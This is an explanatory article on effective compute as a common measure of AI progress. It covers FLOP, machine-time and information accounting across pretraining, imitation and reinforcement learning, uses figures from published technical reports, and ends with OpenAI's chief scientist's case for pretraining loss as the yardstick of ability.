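# Effective compute as a common measure for imitation, self-supervised prediction and reinforcement learning

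## What is effective compute, and what are the three kinds of training?

Effective compute measures progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by expressing a trained system's ability as the amount of computation that a fixed, usually older training method would have needed to produce an equally able system. For example, if a developer trains a model in 2026 and the methods of 2023 would have needed ten times as much computation to match it, the model's effective compute is ten times its physical compute, the computation actually performed. Researchers use the measure to separate the effect of more computation from the effect of better methods, and forecasters use it to combine the two on one scale.

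The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. (FLOP per second, the usual figure for a chip's speed, is a different quantity.) A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a model with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ tokens, a common rule of thumb puts the total at

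$$C \approx 6ND$$

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took roughly $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

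### Prediction, imitation and reinforcement

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower or raise a quantity called the training objective. A current language model goes through three kinds of training before release.

Self-supervised prediction comes first, in the stage known as pretraining. The model works through a huge body of text, most of it from the web, and at every position assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

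$$L_{\text{pred}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $w_1, w_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the text, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the input is "So long and thanks for" and the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, so the loss is $-\ln 0.44$, or about 0.82. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss drops to about 0.11. This training is called "self-supervised" because the text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label it.

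When researchers measure ability by pretraining loss, they mean this same average over held-out text, which the model did not see in training. Some report perplexity instead, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently.

Imitation comes next. A base model, fresh from pretraining, continues text and does not reliably follow instructions: given "Translate to French: The small dog", an early GPT model simply carried on in English about the dog crossing a road. Developers fix this with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are pairs of an instruction $x$ and a good response $y$ from a person or another model. The loss is

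$$L_{\text{imit}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The formula for imitation is almost the same as the one for prediction, but the text comes from a demonstrator whom the developers want the model to copy, and only the tokens of the response count. If the instruction is to translate the Spanish sentence "No tenía lavandería" into English, the model is penalized for assigning low probability to "It didn't have a laundry facility", but not for failing to predict the Spanish. Because the two formulas are so similar, the border between prediction and imitation is blurred in practice.

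Reinforcement learning (RL) gives the model no text to copy. The model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the objective as an expected reward, which for a language model comes to

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

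The prompt $x$ comes from a set of tasks $\mathcal{D}$, the answer $y$ from the model itself (the "policy" $\pi_\theta$, in the language of RL), and $R$ is the reward. Training climbs this quantity by following its gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where the second factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely, and the first factor decides how far to move and whether forwards or backwards. The baseline $b$ is often just the average reward.

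Jurafsky and Martin give a school math problem about someone who eats two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 each. The correct answer is 48 slices. If a model makes eight attempts, or rollouts, and two reach 48, then with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. Each rollout's weight is its reward minus this average, so correct rollouts get 0.75 and wrong ones get −0.25. The update makes the reasoning in the two correct rollouts more likely and the reasoning in the other six less likely. If all eight had failed, every weight would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem, so this kind of RL needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

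The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes between RL from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer, and RL with verifiable rewards, which developers use for tasks such as maths and code where factual correctness matters. Jurafsky and Martin count four stages of training, with preference alignment and RL for reasoning as separate steps. Both count as RL here because in both the model learns from a judgement of its answer.

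### From a scaling curve to a definition

A scaling curve shows how ability changes with training compute when developers use one method at many sizes. For pretraining loss the curve is strikingly regular. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it in 2022 as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The constant $E$ is the error that remains however large the model and dataset are, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error due to the model's finite size, and the third is the error due to finite data. Researchers estimate the constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from many training runs.

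An improved method reaches any given level of ability with less compute, so its curve lies to the left of the old one. The size of the shift is the efficiency factor. Effective compute is usually defined as physical compute times this factor, as in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

The trouble is that a factor has to be relative to something. A more careful wording brings the hidden choices into the open. The effective compute of a model is the physical compute that a stated reference recipe would need to reach the same score on a stated yardstick. The reference recipe is a training method, dataset and architecture that stay fixed while only the scale changes. The yardstick is whatever decides that two models are equally good: a loss, a benchmark, an index built from many benchmarks. If the reference recipe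 scores $S_{\text{ref}}(C)$ with compute $C$, a model with score $s$ has

$$C_{\text{eff}} = S_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(s)$$

and its efficiency factor is $C_{\text{eff}}/C$. For that inverse to exist, the reference recipe has to keep improving with scale and has to reach $s$ eventually.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two choices matter. A new model has used $10^{23}$ FLOP, and its loss is 0.40 above the floor. With reference recipe A, the loss above the floor is $(C/10^{20})^{-0.1}$, which reaches 0.40 at $10^{24}$ FLOP. With recipe B, an older design, it is $(C/10^{20})^{-0.08}$, which reaches 0.40 only at $10^{25}$ FLOP. Suppose also that the new model's data contained a lot of arithmetic but no more general knowledge than before.

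| Reference recipe | Yardstick | Compute the recipe needs to match | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pretraining loss | $10^{24}$ FLOP | 10 |
| B | Pretraining loss | $10^{25}$ FLOP | 100 |
| A | Arithmetic test | $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 30 |
| A | Trivia quiz | $10^{23}$ FLOP | 1 |

The four effective compute figures range over two orders of magnitude, and none is wrong, even though they all describe one model and one physical training run.

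A further choice, which Anson Ho pointed out in an earlier essay, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, is whether to scale the old method up until it matches the new or scale the new method down until it matches the old. People often conflate the two, but they give the same factor only if the curves are parallel. Suppose the new method's loss above the floor is $(C/10^{20})^{-2/15}$, which passes through the same 0.40 at $10^{23}$ FLOP but falls faster than recipe A's. Scaling A up to match the new model gives the factor of 10 in the table. Scaling the new method down to match what A does with $10^{23}$ FLOP gives only about 5.6. The level of performance matters in real data too. Ho cites work on image classifiers in which the time for required compute to halve differed by an order of magnitude depending on the performance threshold.

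### How researchers came to measure it

Effective compute grew out of a simpler exercise in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later designs needed to equal AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. They retrained a series of published networks on the same image collection, ImageNet, noted how many passes through the data each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1% (an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses), and calculated the operations used up to that point. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute, a halving every 16 months. Hardware on the original Moore's law trend would have improved 11-fold in that time.

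The factor of 44 depends on how long AlexNet was trained. It had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and Hernandez and Brown calculated that the factor would have been 30 if training had stopped there.

They then combined this efficiency trend with the growth of computing budgets. The largest training runs used 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012, and they estimated that each operation accomplished about 25 times as much, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. Their definition of effective compute was close to the careful one above: the compute needed to bring 2012 models to current ability by scaling up compute, parameters and data, with some tuning but no other innovation. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest. They also reported efficiency gains on other tasks, including 61-fold for machine translation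 over three years and 8-fold for the game of Go over one year. The Go systems learned by RL, so the idea was not limited to prediction, but each factor only compared systems on the same task.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, carried the method over to text. They gathered some 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on standard test corpora, started from Hoffmann's scaling law, and let the parameters and data of a model published in year $Y$ count for more than their face value:

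$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

With $C \approx 6ND$, effective compute is $C$ times $e^{(\alpha'+\beta')(Y-Y_0)}$, so the efficiency factor grows exponentially from the reference year $Y_0$. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). Compounded from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a factor of 22,000. Ho and colleagues were rightly wary of this number, because no pair of models in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain and some innovations help only at large scale.

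### How uncertain the rate remains

By 2026 Anson Ho preferred the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress", because better data may account for most of the progress. His best guess was that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The error bars on the published pretraining estimates he collected run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. These estimates are uncertain partly because developers often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks saturate within a few years, and the statistical models tend to assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at a given date. Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this last assumption, true growth could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's own papers had found. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a separate analysis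 that used a different capability index, estimated 16 to 60 times a year.

More data would narrow these ranges, but there may be no single factor to find. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), trained small models with both the transformer, the design behind current language models, and the LSTM, an older one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3-fold at $10^{15}$ FLOP to 26-fold at $3 \times 10^{16}$. A straight extrapolation puts it above 20,000-fold at $10^{23}$, though the experiments stopped far short of that, at $10^{18}$. If the advantage keeps growing like this, a fast measured rate of progress could come largely from scaling up a couple of old ideas.

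Distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, can make training look more efficient than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The usual accounting treats this as an efficiency gain of more than thirty-fold, but it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Ho notes that a developer whose largest model used $10^{25}$ FLOP cannot use distillation to produce a better model with the same compute.

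### Why three kinds of training strain the measure

Ho and colleagues explicitly excluded fine-tuning and other post-training from their 2024 estimate. This let them use a single objective and one smooth curve, because their measure, loss on held-out text, was the same quantity that pretraining reduces.

RL optimizes reward rather than prediction loss, so it may make a model far better at mathematics and no better at predicting Wikipedia. Measured by loss, the whole RL stage would then have an efficiency factor of about 1. Measured by a mathematics benchmark, the factor might be enormous or undefined, because a reference recipe that only predicts text might need an absurd amount of compute to match the score, or might never match it. Hernandez and Brown anticipated this problem for new abilities in general, and advised looking at the whole scaling curve when the factor is astronomical.

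RL is also too important to treat as a minor final step. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 in 2025 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and concentrated on scaling post-training on a smaller model. But developers publish so little about post-training compute that Ho found no reliable way to estimate its trend.

The stages also interact. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) recreated the whole sequence in chess, with pretraining on human games, fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, and then RL. Performance rose more steeply with RL compute in models pretrained on more data. The gain from a given amount of RL compute therefore depends on the starting model, and a curve for RL alone applies only to the starting model used to measure it.

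So effective compute lacks a common unit for the three training objectives. To calculate a total for a run that mixes them, researchers must estimate how much extra pretraining would have produced the same improvement as a given amount of fine-tuning or RL. This estimate is called a compute-equivalent gain when it is expressed as a multiple of the reference recipe's compute. It may change with the metric used to measure improvement, the scale and the starting model.

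Even with a perfect unit of effective compute, it would be unclear how to divide credit for an ability among the stages of training. Suppose a model solves the pizza problem reliably after RL. It probably learned multiplication from web text and the habit of answering step by step from demonstrations, and RL then made the model reliable. If it would fail without any one of these stages, then removing each in turn and measuring how much ability is lost would credit every stage with nearly all of the ability, and the shares would add up to far more than 100%.

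## What should be counted as the input: operations, machine time or information?

Converting RL into an equivalent amount of pretraining requires measuring how much of each a training run contains. The usual measure is the number of operations, but one could also use machine time (how long the run occupies its chips) or information (how many bits the training signal carries). For pretraining alone the choice hardly matters, because doubling the number of tokens roughly doubles all three. It matters much more when comparing RL with pretraining, because an RL stage with 8.5% as many operations as pretraining can take 17% as much machine time and carry less than a millionth as much information.

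### The cost of a token

The rule $C \approx 6ND$ counts $6N$ operations per token. The forward pass uses $2N$ of them, because it multiplies each of the $N$ parameters by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. The backward pass uses the other $4N$, because it does the same kind of work twice, once to carry the error back to the layer below and once to work out how each parameter should change. Generating a token takes only $2N$ operations because it needs no backward pass.

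$N$ here means active parameters, the ones each token uses. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters, of which each token uses 35 billion. The number of operations per token therefore depends on the 35 billion, although all the parameters take up memory. The $6N$ rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which is small for short texts and grows with length.

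Pretraining and imitation both cost $6N$ per token. In imitation only the response counts towards the loss, but the training pass has to run through the prompt as well, so prompt tokens cost as much as the others. RL costs $2N$ to generate each token of a rollout and $6N$ to learn from it. If training uses $n$ rollouts of $T$ tokens, and the model generates $k$ rollouts for every one that training uses, then

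$$C_{\text{RL}} \approx nT\,(2kN + 6N)$$

As an example of the sizes involved, a hypothetical model M has $10^{11}$ active parameters. Its developer pretrains it on $10^{13}$ tokens, fine-tunes it on $10^9$ tokens of demonstrations, and then runs RL on $10^6$ tasks with 64 rollouts per task and $10^4$ tokens per rollout. The rollouts total $6.4 \times 10^{11}$ tokens. In the simplest case, training uses all of them, so $k = 1$. The last column of the table assumes that generation uses the chips one fifth as efficiently as training does.

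| Stage of M's training | Tokens | FLOP | Share of pretraining FLOP | Share of pretraining machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | $10^{13}$ | $6 \times 10^{24}$ | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | $10^9$ | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| RL, generating | $6.4 \times 10^{11}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 2.1% | 10.7% |
| RL, learning | the same tokens | $3.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 6.4% | 6.4% |
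| RL, total | $6.4 \times 10^{11}$ | $5.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 8.5% | 17.1% |

Imitation is a rounding error in this budget. RL uses about 850 times as many operations.

### What a real RL run adds

M's developer wastes nothing, which is unrealistic. Microsoft AI's recipe starts each task with 16 trial rollouts and drops the task if fewer than 5% or more than 80% of them succeed. The remaining tasks get a full group of 128 rollouts, and a second filter drops the group if its success rate falls outside 10% to 80%. The filters remove groups with nearly uniform results because the model learns almost nothing from them, but generating those rollouts still uses operations.

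Rollouts can also go stale, because developers keep the hardware busy by having one set of chips generate while another learns, so a long rollout may come from an outdated version of the model. Microsoft AI discards any rollout generated by a model more than 40 training steps behind the current one. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a programming model from the code-editor company Cursor, describes a different remedy, in which the generating machines can switch to newer parameters in the middle of a rollout. If M's developer discarded one rollout for each one kept, $k$ would be 2 and RL would rise from 8.5% to 10.7% of pretraining FLOP. Doubling the rollouts adds only about a quarter to RL's operations, because generating a rollout takes fewer operations than learning from it.

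Grading can take more compute than generating. A program that checks a number or runs some tests needs hardly any FLOP, but many tasks need a model as the judge. To judge helpfulness and style, Microsoft AI built a reward model from its own base model. The reward model scores $k'$ candidate responses together, and does this $k'$ times with the order rotated, because the score of the first response in the list is the most reliable. It therefore processes each response $k'$ times, at $2N$ FLOP per token each time. With four candidates, grading takes $8N$ per token, as much as generating the token and learning from it combined.

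Reinforcement learning also needs environments, the simulated workplaces in which a model attempts its tasks. In software engineering, each one is a sealed container holding a code repository, a problem statement and hidden tests. Running the container mostly uses ordinary processors and adds little to a FLOP count, but building it can take a lot of AI time. Microsoft AI had a language-model agent try to build environments from 4.87 million proposed code changes, and 265,617 of them passed all the checks. If each attempt took $10^5$ tokens from a model with 35 billion active parameters, all the attempts together would take about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or half a percent of the company's pretraining compute. The company filtered mathematics problems in a similar way, having four grades of model each attempt every problem several times to establish how hard it was.

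Whether this preparatory work counts as training compute is a matter of convention. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt sensibly suggests counting the compute as training if a developer gets more environments by running models for longer, as with self-play. Under his rule, the cost of paying people to build environments is left out of the compute total because it resembles the cost of buying data.

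The usual accounting of distillation omits the teacher's compute, which can be much larger than that of the imitation stage. Suppose M's billion tokens of demonstrations came from another model of the same size. Writing them took $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, a third of the compute used to learn from them. Training the teacher may have taken $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, ten thousand times the compute of the whole imitation stage.

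Compute spent on other models can also be missed when all the training happens inside a single company. Microsoft AI used RL to train three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for programming and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a mid-trained model on the specialists' rollouts and finished with a light round of RL. Counting only the training of the final model's parameters would include pretraining, some imitation and a little RL, but would miss the three runs in which most of the reasoning was learned. Effective compute has to include those runs because they produced the specialists that the final model imitated.

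Even a full account of this kind leaves out some of what a developer spends. When Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, it counted only the final training run. It adds that GPT-5 probably took more in total once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Failed runs and experiments add to the cost of progress, but they are usually left out of effective compute because the reference recipe would need its own experiments too, and nobody knows how many.

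### Why generation takes longer than its operations suggest

Chips rarely run at their rated speed. The fraction of that speed they reach is called utilisation, and it differs between the stages of training because the stages use the hardware differently.

During pretraining, the model already has the whole text, so a chip can fetch a parameter from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. During generation, each token depends on the one before, so for a single rollout the chip has to fetch every active parameter again for each new token. If each parameter is stored in two bytes, the chip performs about one operation per byte fetched. A current AI chip can perform roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

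Generating several hundred rollouts at once is more efficient because they can share each fetch of the model's weights from memory. But each rollout has its own cache, a stored record of the tokens so far. The chip has to reread this cache at each step, and rollouts cannot share it. Microsoft AI found that memory for these caches was the main bottleneck in tasks with a single long answer, where a rollout can run to 128,000 tokens.

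Estimates of the gap vary. Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and fine-tuning, and 5% to 20% for RL. The midpoints, 25% and 12.5%, differ by a factor of two. M's run has the same ratio. Its generation is five times less efficient, but most of its operations are in the learning step, so RL as a whole takes twice as much machine time per operation as pretraining.

Microsoft AI's largest RL job points to a bigger gap. It used 4,096 chips to generate rollouts and 768 for learning. Learning takes three times as many operations per token, so a split based on operations would have given it more chips than generation. If both groups were busy throughout, generation took 16 times as much chip time per operation as learning, including the time spent on discarded rollouts. With 16 in place of five, M's RL would take 41% as much machine time as its pretraining, though still 8.5%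 as many useful operations. Not every job is this lopsided, as Microsoft AI gives about five generation chips per learning chip as the upper end of what it saw.

The choice of unit can reverse which method looks better. Microsoft AI measures improvements by an efficiency gain, which is the efficiency factor above with the input counted in either FLOP or training time. The company compared its chosen design, which alternates expert layers with ordinary ones, against an alternative with experts in every layer plus one expert that all tokens share. The alternative scored 1.03 in FLOP terms, slightly better than the baseline, but 0.82 in training time, which is clearly worse.

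Microsoft AI mostly uses FLOP, for a reason that also applies to effective compute. Engineers have spent years tuning software for established designs, so a measure based on machine time would favour those designs over new ones. Machine time is also awkward for comparing methods across years, because an hour on a 2026 chip is not equivalent to an hour on a 2020 chip. Operations are therefore the better unit for the definition, and laws that set compute thresholds count them too. But a developer deciding whether to spend the next month on pretraining or RL pays for chips by the hour, and a FLOP count makes RL look cheaper than it is.

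FLOP counts also depend on convention. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. The chips perform these extra operations, but Microsoft AI excludes them from its utilisation figures, as does the $6N$ rule.

### What is known about real runs

Developers have published very few figures for calculating RL's share of training compute. The most direct statement is in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), about an earlier model in the Composer series. Cursor scaled up RL 20-fold from the previous version, using the same pretrained model, and reported that post-training compute "even surpasses the amount used to pretrain the base model".

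That disclosure is imprecise. Post-training can include more than RL. Cursor gave no FLOP figure, did not name the base model, and did not say whether "compute" meant operations or chip time, a choice that could easily change the ratio by a factor of two. A ratio above one is also weak evidence of absolute size, because it can result from a modest base model as well as from an enormous RL run. Cursor's later model Composer 2 starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 32 billion active parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot pretrained, so counting only Cursor's own compute would leave out the training that gave the model most of what it learned from text.

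Microsoft AI disclosed enough to calculate its pretraining compute. It trained a model with 35 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, then on 3.55 trillion more in a "mid-training" phase weighted towards science, mathematics and code. At $6N$ FLOP per token, that makes about $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, close to M's total, with a model a third the size and three times as many tokens. The main run used 8,192 chips at about 20% utilisation, which works out at roughly 18 days. The largest RL job used 4,864 chips and would have had to run for about 30 days to use as much chip time. Its actual length isn't public, so RL's share can't be calculated.

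Greenblatt guessed that the RL run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, probably used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining. He was counting GPU time, including the effect of RL's lower efficiency, so if o3's run had M's proportions, it would have used about half as many operations as that pretraining. GPT-4 is also an older model than o3's own base, which Greenblatt took to be GPT-4.1. OpenAI disclosed only a relative figure. A chart shown briefly in the launch video put o3's RL compute at ten times that of o1, the previous model.

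| Run | What is known | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | Post-training compute exceeds the base model's pretraining compute | Disclosed by Cursor, without FLOP figures |
| MAI-Thinking-1, pretraining and mid-training | About $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | Estimated from parameters and tokens that Microsoft AI disclosed |
| MAI-Thinking-1, largest RL job | 4,096 chips generating, 768 learning | Disclosed by Microsoft AI |
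| o3, RL relative to o1 | 10 times as much compute | Disclosed by OpenAI |
| o3, RL relative to GPT-4's pretraining | About equal in GPU time | Estimated; a guess published by Redwood Research |

So M's 8.5% is on the low side for a 2026 model that relies heavily on RL. M would need twelve times as many rollouts for its RL to match its pretraining in operations, and six times as many to match it in machine time. The extra rollouts might not produce a proportionate gain.

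### Information as the unit

Operations and machine time measure effort but don't account for how much a model can learn from each token. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that pretraining and RL differ most in this respect.

The argument starts from the size of a model's vocabulary. GPT-3 chose among about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 among about 100,000. Picking out one item from a list of that size takes about 16 bits, since $2^{16}$ is 65,536. So the next token of a text can tell a model at most about 16 bits. A rollout that either passes or fails tells it much less. If the model passes with probability $p$, the result carries on average

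$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit at $p = 0.5$, when the result is a coin toss. In the pizza problem, where two attempts in eight succeeded, each attempt carried about 0.81 bits. At a pass rate of 1% it would be 0.08. (A single success at 1% is worth more than six bits, but it comes so rarely that the average stays low.)

A rollout of $10^4$ tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, compared with at most 16 for text, so the bounds differ by a factor of 160,000. Ord considered $10^4$ tokens a reasonable ballpark for the first generation of reasoning models. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guessed a million tokens per rollout, which would make the ratio 100 times larger.

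Ord also offered a tighter figure for text. The next token provides about 11 bits of information to a model that uses only token frequencies, and perhaps 3 bits to a well-trained model that uses the preceding passage. Using 3 bits instead of 16 lowers the factor for M's rollouts from 160,000 to 30,000. Ord checked the figure against GPT-4, which he took to have about $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{13}$ tokens of training data. At around 30 bits per parameter, that gives 3 bits of storage per training token. The match is suggestive at best, because a network may store less than its capacity.

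Applied to M, the bounds rearrange the whole budget.

| Stage of M's training | Share of pretraining FLOP | Most information it could deliver | Share of pretraining information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100% | $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ bits | 100% |
| Imitation | 0.01% | $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ bits | 0.01% |
| RL | 8.5% | $6.4 \times 10^7$ bits | 0.00004% |

In the same training run, RL used 850 times as many operations as imitation, but the upper bound on its information input was at least 250 times smaller.

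Some experimental evidence supports the idea that RL delivers little information. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers model fine-tuning, studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains only a small add-on. Each large matrix $W$ becomes $W + \gamma BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with few entries and $\gamma$ is a constant. The rank sets how thin they are, and so how much the add-on can hold. In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank add-ons kept pace for a while and then fell behind, as if they had run out of capacity. In RL on mathematics problems, even a rank-1 add-on did as well as training the entire model.

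Thinking Machines had expected this, reasoning that a rollout supplies only about one bit of information. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so the rewards contained at most about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 add-on had 3 million parameters. By the same estimate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by RL from a base model, received about 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million rollouts.

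The result is consistent with the bound but does not confirm it. At 16 bits per parameter, the add-on could have held up to 48 million bits, 150 times what the rewards contained, so it would still have had room if the model had learned far more than one bit per rollout from RL. The experiment does show that a very small change to a network can hold everything the network learns from a useful course of RL.

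### Why bits make a poor currency

Ord himself raised the first objection, which is that these figures are ceilings and a model may learn much less than they allow. A higher ceiling for pretraining therefore does not prove that pretraining teaches more. Part of the gap is certainly an illusion, because the 3 bits per token that a well-trained model still "gains" include the irreducible error, the constant $E$ in the scaling law. This error counts as information every time, but no model can learn anything general from it, just as none could from a page of random digits, which carries more bits per character than any textbook.

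Ord defends the argument by pointing to the size of the ratio. For a model to learn as much per token from RL on million-token rollouts as from pretraining, it would have to be learning less than one bit from every million tokens of pretraining text, which is hard to reconcile with how much the models know. This seems right about the quantity of information, but it leaves open whether quantity is what matters.

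The second objection is that bits differ in usefulness. Ord grants this too. Whether an attempt at a task succeeded is nearly always worth knowing for that task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops the objection into a fuller reply to Ord. It argues that most of the information pretraining supplies is noise for any particular task, and that the influence of all the other tokens drowns out the useful bits. RL supplies very few bits, but all of them are about the task.

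The essay supports this with two observations from practice. One is that RL often brings clear gains within ten training steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve nothing visible. But steps are an unreliable unit for this comparison, because a single step in Microsoft AI's recipe can contain up to 12,000 sequences, so ten steps may represent more than 100,000 attempts.

The other observation is that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts works less well than RL, even though fine-tuning scores every token and RL scores only the outcome. If bits per token determined performance, fine-tuning should work much better. This is a good argument against a naive count that treats every scored token as new information, but a weaker one against Ord. The model wrote those tokens itself, so they contain no information about the world that it did not already have. The only new information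 is that the attempt succeeded, which is the same single bit RL would have used.

The essay agrees with Ord that RL provides little information, and uses this to explain why RL works only on strong base models. It argues that a few well-targeted bits can adjust a model that already nearly succeeds, but could never teach a model a language from scratch. Ord thinks the scarcity shows up as a lack of breadth. He expects RL to make models very good at the tasks developers choose, but to produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with each larger round of pretraining.

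A third reply is that a reward need not be a single bit. A grader can award partial marks. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Feedback on particular moments in a rollout has more promise. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a nonexistent tool during a rollout of hundreds of thousands of tokens. The mistake barely affects the final reward, so the training system inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools, which changes the model's token probabilities. Training then moves the unhinted model towards those probabilities, for that turn only. This provides a signal for every token of the turn. It is also a form of imitation, with the hinted model as the demonstrator, and the extra information comes from whatever wrote the hint.

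Bits are therefore not interchangeable, as units of input need to be. An extra operation of pretraining is worth about as much as the one before it, at least over a short stretch of the scaling curve, whereas the worth of an extra bit depends almost entirely on what it is about. Using bits would also make the efficiency factors absurd. M's RL stage delivers at most one bit for every 2.5 million from pretraining. If that stage improved M as much as 10% more pretraining would have, it would be 250,000 times as efficient per bit, and the number would mostly reflect how many of the bits in web text are useless for that improvement.

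Counting information is more useful for predicting when RL compute will be wasted. Tasks that are far too hard or far too easy use as many operations as any others but yield almost no information, because $H(p)$ approaches zero as the success rate $p$ nears 0 or 1. Microsoft AI's second filter, which keeps success rates between 10% and 80%, in effect requires the average rollout to carry at least 0.47 bits.

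## Which measure of ability can serve for all three kinds of training?

Calculating effective compute requires a measure of a model's ability as well as a count of the operations used in training. The same measure has to work for a base model trained only to predict text and for the finished model after imitation and RL. Researchers mostly use pretraining loss, a capability index that combines many benchmarks, or a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete. In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about the first two, and both released figures that AI companies normally keep secret.

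### The case for pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for loss in an essay that OpenAI published in November 2026. He wants developers to adopt it as a shared measure of progress and agree not to cross certain limits until they can monitor models better. He reports loss as log-perplexity, another name for the average loss per token. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Groundbreaking results started to appear when OpenAI began testing a model at about 0.76 on open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

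Pachocki favors loss largely because, unlike benchmarks, it has stayed informative across generations of models. GPT-4 had largely saturated the benchmarks that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and running most of today's benchmarks on GPT-2 would be pointless. As loss fell, models gained abilities that nobody had predicted from the number: fluent conversation with GPT-3.5, productive step-by-step reasoning with GPT-4, and advanced cybersecurity and mathematics at losses below 0.8. Developers can also measure loss before RL begins, so it could give early warning of abilities that no benchmark tests yet. Pachocki thinks the later stages of training mostly draw out abilities the model gained in pretraining. That is disputed, but if he is right, the base model's loss is the most fundamental thing to measure.

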